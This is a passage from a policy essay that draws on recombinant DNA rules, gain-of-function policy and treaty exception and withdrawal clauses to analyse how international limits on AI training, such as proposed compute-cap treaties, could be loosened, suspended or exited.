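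About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, under containment matched to the presumed hazard of each experiment. The NIH committee turned this principle into guidelines, which the agency issued in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment.

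Nobody had measured the hazards, so the levels were guesses. Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH director at the time, describes the committee in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

Evidence about the hazards came in gradually. In feeding studies, K-12 did not establish itself in the human gut. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease thought it very unlikely that anyone could accidentally turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. The NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested the fear that K-12 carrying viral DNA could infect animals. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The living bacteria did not infect the mice. When the team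 injected the joined DNA without the bacteria, some forms did cause infection, though far less readily than the virus itself. Critics took this as a sign of a new route for infection.

NIH loosened the guidelines over about three years.

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments it now judged harmless, lowered containment for others and added a procedure for further changes |
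| January 1980 | Lowered containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment again and simplified notification further |
| July 1981 | Exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Revised the guidelines again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

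In April 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 call for a moratorium, proposed going further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group disagreed, and its chair, Susan Gottesman, drafted an alternative that kept the rules mandatory and required prior review of certain experiments. The advisory committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

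### Why the relaxation worked, and what it left out

For the first two and a half years, there was no plan for relaxing the restrictions. The 1976 guidelines promised frequent revision but gave no procedure for it. Fredrickson writes that they clearly needed revising within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for 30 months. During that time, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Opponents filed two lawsuits in May 1977, one to stop all such research and the other to stop the Rowe and Martin experiment. A party that wants to keep a restriction can block a study that might justify removing it, so the parties to an arrangement should agree on the studies, and on who pays for them, when they agree on the restriction.

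The 1978 revision supplied the missing procedure. Johnson explains that anyone could propose a change, but it had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH director then made the decision. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology. Fredrickson thought the long public argument had one benefit, that even the fiercest opponents could no longer complain that nobody had consulted them.

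Grading the experiments mattered at least as much as the procedure. Because the guidelines treated E. coli K-12 separately, NIH could loosen the rules for the one host researchers had studied thoroughly and keep stricter rules for others. Under a single rule for all recombinant DNA, anyone who wanted to loosen restrictions on the safest experiment would have had to argue about the most dangerous one too. NIH also funded most of the research, so it could enforce the rules without a new law, and the scientists asking for looser rules largely trusted it.

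Luck also helped. The feared hazard turned out to be small for most of the work, and no disaster interrupted the loosening of restrictions. If a laboratory worker had caught a serious infection in 1980, even from an unrelated germ, the later steps might have taken much longer.

The omissions were serious. The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and set aside deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes, and critics have faulted the meeting for this ever since. The scientists also began with too little advice from outside their field. Fredrickson regretted the absence of infection specialists, who could have said earlier how improbable an epidemic strain of K-12 was. The guidelines never legally bound private companies, although most chose to follow them.

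In June 1982 the committee decided against banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly violating it, partly with the new genetic techniques. Although a ban in American funding guidelines would hardly have stopped Soviet weapons scientists, the committee was relying on the convention to contain a danger that its own rules left out, and nobody was inspecting whether countries complied.

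The guidelines are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them. The draft would cover all biological hazards in laboratory research, including natural germs, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Under the draft, a local committee could lower containment on its own for certain experiments at the second of four safety levels, but would need NIH's permission to go below the minimum for the two most dangerous groups of germs. Local approvals would last at most three years, after which researchers would have to apply again. The parties responsible for containing an AI model could likewise let its owner approve small changes but require the regulator's consent for anything hard to reverse.

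### Gain-of-function research

American policy on more dangerous experiments has not followed this pattern. Gain-of-function research alters a germ to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily among mammals. Its supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while its critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause followed accidents at federal laboratories, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that a new framework replaced the pause in December 2017. Under the framework, a health department panel reviewed any proposal likely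 to create, transfer or use an enhanced germ that could cause a pandemic, before NIH decided whether to fund it.

The lifting of the U.S. moratorium on funding high-risk virus research had some features of a good relaxation, including a formal study of risks and benefits and a replacement safeguard. But the change was smaller than it looked, because the NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the pause, as its director, Francis Collins, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Critics still doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks.

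The government later wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The policy never took effect, though universities had already prepared for it. The order also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. An NIH notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers gave institutions until 30 June to search their projects for work that met the definition.

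The deadline for the new policy passed in early September 2025 with nothing published, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that month. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) came out on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that might fall into that category can receive federal money only after a new independent body has reviewed it and confirmed that it doesn't.

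The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body has been set up. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body, 120 for guidance to research institutions and 180 for each department's own guidance, so the last deadline falls in January 2027. If officials miss these deadlines, the suspension stays in force and they don't have to defend it. This cautious default may be right for viruses that could start a pandemic, but it gives officials no incentive to finish the work.

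The policy also does not specify any finding that would allow a banned type of experiment to resume, though the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, taking account of new risks and problems in carrying it out. The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad categories, arguing that stopping this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

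Bad design explains only part of the difference from recombinant DNA, because the flu risk is also harder to test. Rowe and Martin could test the feared accident on mice with a mouse virus. Researchers cannot directly test whether an altered flu virus would spread among people, and making the virus to study it is the experiment in dispute. Decades without an escape would also prove little, because one escape could kill millions. Since 2020, the unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory has raised the perceived threat without settling how likely such accidents are.

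Still, the government could have graded the restrictions more finely. For instance, it could have set separate conditions for work with weakened strains and paid for a national record of laboratory accidents. Instead, each policy replaced the last, and researchers had to learn new definitions each time.

### Finke's conditions for ending an AI treaty

Anyone who wants governments to limit AI by treaty faces the same problem. In July 2026 Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asked what should allow such a treaty to loosen or end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, then raise the cap gradually as conditions are met. None of the comparable treaties in the study, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, lists specific achievements that would end it. Their exit provisions mostly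 cover a country that wants to leave early.

Finke judges a condition by four criteria and ranks them in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a country whose view of AI changes still has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell when the condition has been met, from evidence they all trust.
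4. Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from using it safely. Less fearful governments would care relatively more about the last three criteria. Finke then rates seven kinds of condition.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
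|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits last indefinitely | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

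"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts could judge it, but Finke thinks it is hard to decide what to ask them. If the council must estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, governments may reject its answer because they weigh mass unemployment or rogue AI differently. Narrower questions are easier to settle, such as whether a capable model has withstood a fixed amount of attack by well-paid testers, or whether researchers can explain its outputs using a complete set of internal features that people can understand. Finke doesn't recommend any of these tests and says that none would be enough on its own.

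The recommended treaty would therefore leave the conditions for relaxing restrictions to be decided later. During its five-year term, a new organisation would propose them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A country could also leave earlier by giving four months' notice.

The ratings are one author's judgement, and some seem inconsistent with the accompanying argument. The absence of incidents is rated "medium" for accuracy, although Finke calls it weak evidence and doubts that a quiet period under the limits shows what would happen without them. It is rated "high" for verifiability, although Finke notes that people may dispute whether AI caused an incident and that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage one. The rule of three suggests lowering both ratings.

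The ratings don't lead to the recommendation either. If a reader scores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 and weights the four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and the absence of incidents second with 21. The recommended approach has no total because it has no rating on accuracy, the most important criterion. The omission is reasonable, since nobody can rate conditions that don't exist yet, but the case for waiting therefore depends on the hope that five years of work will produce good conditions.

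A bigger problem is that the limits end by default unless the parties agree to a two-year extension. A country that wants them to end can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait. Finke recognises part of this danger, warning that developers who expect a fixed-term treaty to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. Finke also suggests letting a chosen group of the parties approve the conditions, which would take the veto away from the rest. But the group would surely include the United States and China, and either could still let the treaty lapse.

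### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Under Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty, existing limits stay in place unless the executive council agrees by consensus to change them. The council's first members are the United States and China, so both must consent to any lasting change. The agreement has no end date. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. All parties meet every three years to review how the agreement is working.

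The two proposals differ partly because their authors disagree about time. Scher and colleagues think the necessary research could take decades, and that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Finke worries more that countries will refuse to sign, or will cheat, if they see no way out. In Finke's scenario no country can switch off another's chips, so the treaty depends mainly on the damage a violator would suffer to its reputation.

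Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits. These include several years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and a consensus that the methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. But these conditions appear in the explanation of the plan, while the articles on revision and duration leave the decision to the council, so a government that met every condition would still have no right to a higher cap.

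A record of success would also need to be interpreted cautiously, because researchers working under the cap would have achieved it with models much weaker than superintelligence. That success may not carry over, just as a clean record with E. coli K-12, a harmless lab strain, could not show that work with a deadly virus was safe.

The draft provides better for small steps. Its technical body can test models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds still make sense. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the main cap, unless a council member vetoes the exemption. Regulators could use such exemptions much as NIH used K-12, loosening the rules first for the systems they understand best.

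Keeping a cap unchanged also has different effects under the two proposals. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow models as capable as those that need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The cap would in effect loosen 243-fold without a vote. Their draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better training methods. Finke's treaty has only the cap and allows models to keep improving under it. The trend may slow, especially if researchers have less computing power for experiments. But a country that wants looser limits would gain something from every year of deadlock under Finke's treaty, even before the cap lapsed.

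A compromise would keep the cap in force after a deadlock and let an independent panel raise it by a small fixed amount, perhaps doubling it, once outside testers had confirmed the conditions for that step. Either great power could still block further increases by showing that a condition had failed, but neither could end the limits or keep them forever just by refusing to agree. Both would give up some sovereignty, which Finke ranks second, so they might accept the panel only for the first few steps.

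## Writing exception and withdrawal clauses

If a government finds the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty intolerable and can't persuade the others to raise it, it has to comply anyway, break the cap or leave the treaty. An exception clause also lets it suspend one duty temporarily, accept a penalty and stay in the treaty.

An exception clause can make an arrangement last longer. Suppose the held model's owner and a rival developer have both promised to sell only to vetted organisations. The owner then loses its largest customer and can't pay its staff unless it sells more widely. If the arrangement doesn't permit that, the owner breaks its promise, the rival stops complying too, and the arrangement ends over a cash problem that would have lasted a year.

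### What an exception should cost

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model this problem for two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. Every year an unpredictable shock, such as a surge of imports, changes *B*, the amount each government would gain by breaking its promise. Each government knows its own *B* for the current year, but not the other's or any future value.

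A government can keep the promise, suspend it by paying a price *k* and return the next year, or break it without paying, after which neither side ever cooperates again. Suspending is worthwhile only if *k* is no more than a ceiling *K*, the price at which paying and staying is worth exactly as much as leaving. In that case, the government keeps the promise when *B* is below *k* and pays to suspend it when *B* is higher. If *k* is above *K*, it keeps the promise when *B* is below *K* and leaves when *B* is higher. Nobody has to force a government to pay, because it wants to keep the benefits of future cooperation. The trade organisation only has to tell the others whether it has paid.

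Suppose each of the two AI developers could gain 2 (in millions of dollars) by selling to anybody in an ordinary year. Each year, each developer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being short of money, in which case it could gain 40. A breach costs the other developer 10 in lost business. Both value each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, so an income of 1 a year starting next year is worth 9 today. The last column compares each developer's average year with one in which both always comply.

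| Price of a suspension | Ordinary year | Costly year | Result for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspends | Suspends | Loses 5.2 a year, and nobody is restrained |
| 10 | Complies | Suspends, pays and returns | Gains 2 a year |
| 45 | Complies | Leaves for good | The arrangement ends in the first costly year |

Without an arrangement, each developer would lose 4.2 a year, so pricing the exception at 1 is worse than having no arrangement. At a price of 45, the exception costs more than it brings in, so a developer in a costly year must either comply or leave. Leaving brings 40 at once, while a future in which both developers always comply is worth only 9 × 4.2, or about 38, so the developer leaves. Each year there is a 19 percent chance that at least one developer has a costly year, so the arrangement has only a 12 percent chance of lasting ten years.

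The ceiling comes from the same figures. With a price *k* that developers pay only in costly years, the arrangement is worth 7.2 − 0.1*k* a year more to each of them than having none. Paying makes sense while

*k* ≤ 9 × (7.2 − 0.1*k*)

which holds up to a price of about 34. Any price between 2 and 34 therefore keeps both developers in and stops routine use. If a developer is desperate enough to count next year's money at only 70 percent of this year's, the ceiling drops to about 14. A price that suits a rich company can drive out a struggling one.

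The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the arrangement. If a suspension also did 50 worth of damage to hospitals, the total harm to others would be 60 and the developer's gain only 40, but charging the developer 60 would make it leave. Pricing can't solve that problem, so the parties have to limit which duties anyone may suspend. For instance, they might let a developer admit more users under supervision but never let it publish the AI system's weights.

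A fixed price can also become too small to deter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They warn that sums that look very large today might seem trivial if AI brings enormous growth, and that an aggressive government could feign restraint until it was strong enough to break its word. For an AI arrangement, a price set as a share of revenue or computing capacity should remain a deterrent for longer than one set in dollars.

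George Downs and David Rocke reached a related conclusion in 1995. In their model, governments punish a breach by withdrawing cooperation for a limited time. They argue that when domestic politics is unpredictable, states do better with short punishments, because a harsh one would turn one bad year into a lasting collapse. Short punishments deter fewer breaches, so weak enforcement can be deliberate. In the example, a developer would lose more from a single year without cooperation than the 2 it could gain from a breach in an ordinary year, but far less than the 40 it could gain in a costly one. But retaliation also hurts the party that retaliates, and it can look like the start of a general breakdown. Charging a price instead avoids both problems, and the money can pay for something useful, such as repairs to hospital networks.

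Exceptions also make an agreement easier to sign. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that the longer parties expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms. Rosendorff and Milner argue that parties have less reason to hold out if they know they can get temporary relief. In the model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, however, the possibility of complete exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, because deeper commitments make it more likely that a party will leave.

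### When nobody can check the emergency

The usual objection to exception clauses is that parties will invent emergencies to use them. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study the difficult case in which only the government knows how much political pressure it is under. Charging a party to use the exception discourages false claims, because they cost as much as true ones. A developer that would gain 2 from the exception won't pay 10 to use it, so the other parties don't need to see its accounts.

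This works only if somebody enforces the penalty for using the exception. Under GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, a country could protect an industry that imports were seriously injuring, but it had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. Governments used this exception 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 on, they used antidumping duties, which carry no such obligation, more than 2,000 times. Rosendorff and Milner take the difference as evidence that a heavy penalty discourages use, and note that negotiators later reduced the penalty by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use. However, they did not test their model statistically, and the exception also required more proof of injury than the alternatives, which may also explain why governments used it less.

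Later research fits the model less well. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer describes the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's finding that compensation and retaliation became rare even as governments used the GATT exception more, so they faced almost no penalty for using it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT, relies more on proof of injury, which other countries can challenge before its judges. The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003 after losing such a case, so the check worked but took about 20 months.

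Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency. Helfer and two colleagues examined these suspensions worldwide from 1976 to 2007. The countries most likely to declare them formally included stable democracies with strong courts, which usually told other countries what they were suspending and for how long. Governments facing weaker courts gave less information and kept suspensions in place for years. Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including rights they may never suspend, but he found no such increase in democracies. An exception is safer where people at home can challenge the government's claim that there is an emergency.

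The parties can also ration exceptions, which requires no judgement about whether an emergency is real. Under WTO rules, a country that has protected a product from imports must wait at least two years before doing so again, or as long as the protection lasted if that was longer. Under a similar rule, a government that used its exception on a minor problem couldn't use it for a major one that arose during the wait.

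Arms control treaties rarely contain exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner list the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles as examples of treaties without them. They suggest that domestic pressure is weaker and more predictable in arms control than in trade. Another explanation is that a temporary suspension can bring a permanent gain, because engineers who have tested a forbidden weapon can't unlearn the results. AI developers face sudden commercial pressure, as steelmakers do, but a few months of unrestricted training can also produce a model that remains after the suspension ends.

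### How common exits are

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. Koremenos explains in *The Continent of International Law* (2009) that one group of researchers identified the problems states were trying to solve, while a different group answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's terms. Using separate groups reduces the risk that a theory about why states choose certain terms will influence how researchers record them.

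*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that only 19 percent of the agreements have an exception clause, while 70 percent have a withdrawal clause. Only 13 agreements have no exception clause, no withdrawal clause and no end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, reports that over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones end on a set date.

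*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested one explanation for these end dates on a random sample of agreements from the same four fields. States were more likely to choose a limited term when the future was uncertain and they disliked risk, and less likely when a limited term was burdensome. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models how a limited term can help states that don't yet know who will gain most from an agreement. They try it for a few years, see the results and renegotiate. This works badly when the results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little from experience. A renegotiation date is therefore more useful if the parties have studies due before it.

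Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal in a random sample of 142 treaties. Sixty percent had a withdrawal clause, including almost all the human rights treaties but fewer than half of the security treaties. The notice period was most often 12 or six months. If a treaty permits withdrawal but doesn't give a notice period, the default under international law is 12 months. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) point out in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from this default.

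Koremenos and Nau distinguish a notice period, which runs from the day a state announces that it is leaving, from a waiting period, during which no state may give notice. They found longer notice periods where each state would gain by cheating while the others complied, and longer waiting periods where governments worried that they or their successors would later be tempted to abandon the policy. These patterns suggest that negotiators choose the terms with care, but they don't show which terms make treaties last.

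States withdraw from treaties more often than lawyers used to think, but most treaties have no withdrawals. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from 191 of 5,416 multilateral agreements. Some states left to replace an old treaty with a newer one on the same subject. Others used withdrawal, or the threat of it, as leverage. For example, the United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and returned after the organization had changed its conduct.

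A party's view of withdrawal terms will depend on how it expects its power to change. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state expecting to grow stronger will demand either easy exit or a larger share of the benefits. A developer that expects to take the lead in AI has the same reason to ask for a short notice period for withdrawal, and the other parties should ask what they get in return.

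### How much notice to require

Finke derives the proposed four months' notice from the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a centre to house them, members should be able to leave the treaty before the centre is finished. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale centre was 12 months, but one company had finished a frontier facility in about four, so Finke takes four as the limit. This notice period is at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's data, shorter than most but not unusual.

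If builders cut construction time to two months, the same reasoning would give a notice period of two months. If the members then discovered the building site a month late, they could accept only one month's notice. Finke acknowledges that the notice period depends on construction speed and that reliable monitoring of chips would change the calculation. With early warning, the members could accept a longer notice period.

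But the parties that stay need notice too, so that they can prepare for a former member without restrictions. Suppose the hospitals that the held model threatens need four months to finish their repairs, but an outsider can build a data centre in two. A notice period long enough for the hospitals would then be too long for a member that wants to respond to the outsider. The parties could keep the four months and add an exception that lets a member match the outsider's advance at once, in a limited and reversible way, while the notice runs.

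A notice period also gives a state time to change its mind, because it can cancel its withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). South Africa told the United Nations in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A South African court then ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government cancelled the notice in March 2017, seven months before it would have taken effect. Without a notice period, a party can leave the same day it announces its decision, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

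Waiting periods protect an arrangement from some changes of government but not others. In June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The agreement bars notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then requires a year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. President Biden rejoined after the country had been outside the agreement for 107 days. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so leaving required only a year's notice.

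### The end of the ABM Treaty

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their territory against long-range nuclear missiles, except at two small sites each, which they cut to one each in 1974. They reasoned that a country with good missile defences might be tempted to strike first, and that its opponent would build more missiles to get through. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice had to describe those events.

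President George W. Bush wanted missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited, and said so well before the attacks of September 2001. In a speech on 1 May 2001 he called for a new framework to replace the treaty, and in August he said that the United States would withdraw on its own timetable. In October the Pentagon postponed several missile-tracking tests that might have broken the treaty. Talks with Russia about loosening the treaty failed, and on 13 December the United States gave notice of withdrawal to Russia and three other former Soviet republics.

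The notice said that various states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that recent events had shown that some were willing to use them against the United States. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. In a separate public statement, which Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The administration also argued that the Cold War was over and that the other signatory, the Soviet Union, no longer existed.

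Critics replied that the September attackers had used airliners, which no missile shield would have stopped. None of the states that most worried the US government had successfully tested a missile that could reach the American mainland. Missile programmes had been spreading for years, so it was hard to see which event was extraordinary. Critics also said that most of the tests the Pentagon needed could go ahead under the treaty, or under amendments that Russia might accept. They added that Russia and China would respond to a shield with more missiles.

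The treaty had no procedure for settling this argument. It left the judgement to the party that wanted to withdraw, as Helfer says arms control treaties generally do. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued because Congress had not approved the withdrawal, but a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the treaty had ended.

The ABM Treaty ended on 13 June 2002, when the American withdrawal took effect. The immediate reaction was milder than many critics had feared. President Vladimir Putin had called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May he and President George W. Bush had signed a new treaty to cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. But on 14 June Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads and which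 Russia had tied to the survival of the ABM Treaty. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

As in the case of Iraq, the attacks of September 2001 changed only part of the threat assessment, and the government learned almost nothing about missiles from them. They did make it easier for Bush to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which he had largely decided to do already. Requiring a party to give reasons for withdrawing puts its argument on record, but restrains it very little when it is the only judge of those reasons. The six-month notice period was more useful, because it gave both governments time to conclude the new warhead treaty before the withdrawal took effect.

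### North Korea and Japan

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has a similar clause, which requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after inspectors had asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it was lifting the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since all but one day of the notice had already run. Many states rejected this, and Finke notes that several still treat the withdrawal as invalid. The Security Council met in April 2003 but took no action, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A sentence in the treaty requiring a suspended notice to start again from the beginning would have removed the legal shortcut,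 though it would hardly have stopped North Korea from building the bomb.

Any member of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. The treaty limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan wanted equality, and gave notice on 29 December 1934 without having to justify itself. The limits stayed in force for two more years, but all sides used the time to prepare for the treaty's end. Japanese engineers designed battleships nearly twice the permitted size, and Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired.

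The naval powers also wrote one of the few exception clauses in arms control. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States or Japan could exceed its limits on some ships if a country not bound by those limits was building enough to threaten its security. It had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then add in proportion. A successor treaty, which Japan refused to join, contained a similar clause. In 1938 Britain, the United States and France used it to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000, because Japan would not say what it was building. The clause did not slow Japan, but it let the three parties respond together and keep a common limit until war broke out the following year. Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain comparable clauses about competitors.

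### Terms for the held model

With the rival now a party, the two developers and the regulator might agree on the following.

| Question | Exception | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| When may a developer use it? | Once in three years, for up to six months | After the first two years |
| What does it permit? | Up to 50 extra users, with the filters on | An end to all duties except those that survive exit |
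| What does it cost? | 5 percent of the developer's yearly revenue, paid before the first sale | The loss of shared test results and of the regulator's approval |
| How much notice? | 14 days | Four months, starting again if the developer suspends it |
| Who examines the reasons? | Nobody, because the price and the ration do the work | The evaluators, who publish their view within 30 days but cannot block the exit |

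The parties would have to work out the 5 percent from the developers' accounts and recalculate it at each yearly review. The amount should be clearly more than a developer could earn from 50 extra users in a normal year, and less than the arrangement is worth to the poorer of the two.

If an outsider releases an equivalent model, the other parties have little reason to charge for a response. Once the evaluators confirm that the models are equivalent, the parties could waive the price and let both developers add users in equal proportion, as in the London treaty.

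Some duties should continue after a developer leaves the agreement. Helfer notes that investment treaties often protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after a country withdraws. A departing developer could likewise remain bound to keep the held model's weights secure and to report any theft. The parties might also adapt a rule from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which requires a year's notice and keeps a departing state bound while it is at war. In their version, no withdrawal could take effect while the evaluators were investigating a serious incident. This delay could add at most 60 days, so that an open investigation could not bind a developer indefinitely.

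## Checking that a breach could still be answered in time

A developer that withdraws with four months' notice gives everyone else time to prepare, but one that secretly breaks its promise does not. Suppose a rival of the held model's developer has promised not to train an equally capable model, and hospitals need four months to finish their repairs. If the secret training would take ten months, the hospitals can still finish in time as long as the regulator discovers it within six months. If the training would take only three months, they can't finish in time even if the regulator discovers it on the first day.

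The parties therefore need to know their response window, the time they have to respond to a breakout before it succeeds. They also need to keep checking it, because it can shrink even when everyone complies.

### Why the window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a 36-month pause agreed by two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI systems more capable but continue their safety research. Gan takes the idea of a response window from nuclear arms control. In 1989, an American government paper on verifying the START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and being able to counter it in time.

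A follower that cheats can advance in two ways. In the simplest version of the model, its own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month, and learning from the leader's work closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader stands still, the follower draws level after

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

A follower that is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader needs about 12 months to catch up. That is twice its lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

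But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the pace of research, so the pace of research doubles each year. A follower that starts cheating later begins from the same level of capability but does its own research faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two. The catch-up time shrinks even while both countries keep to the agreement and the gap between their best systems stays the same.

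An inspection standard can become inadequate in the same way. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme are fast enough at the start of the pause. But if the follower starts cheating a year into the pause, it will overtake the leader more than a month before the inspectors discover the programme.

### What each side will pay for monitoring

Each country in Gan's example faces four possible outcomes.

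| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

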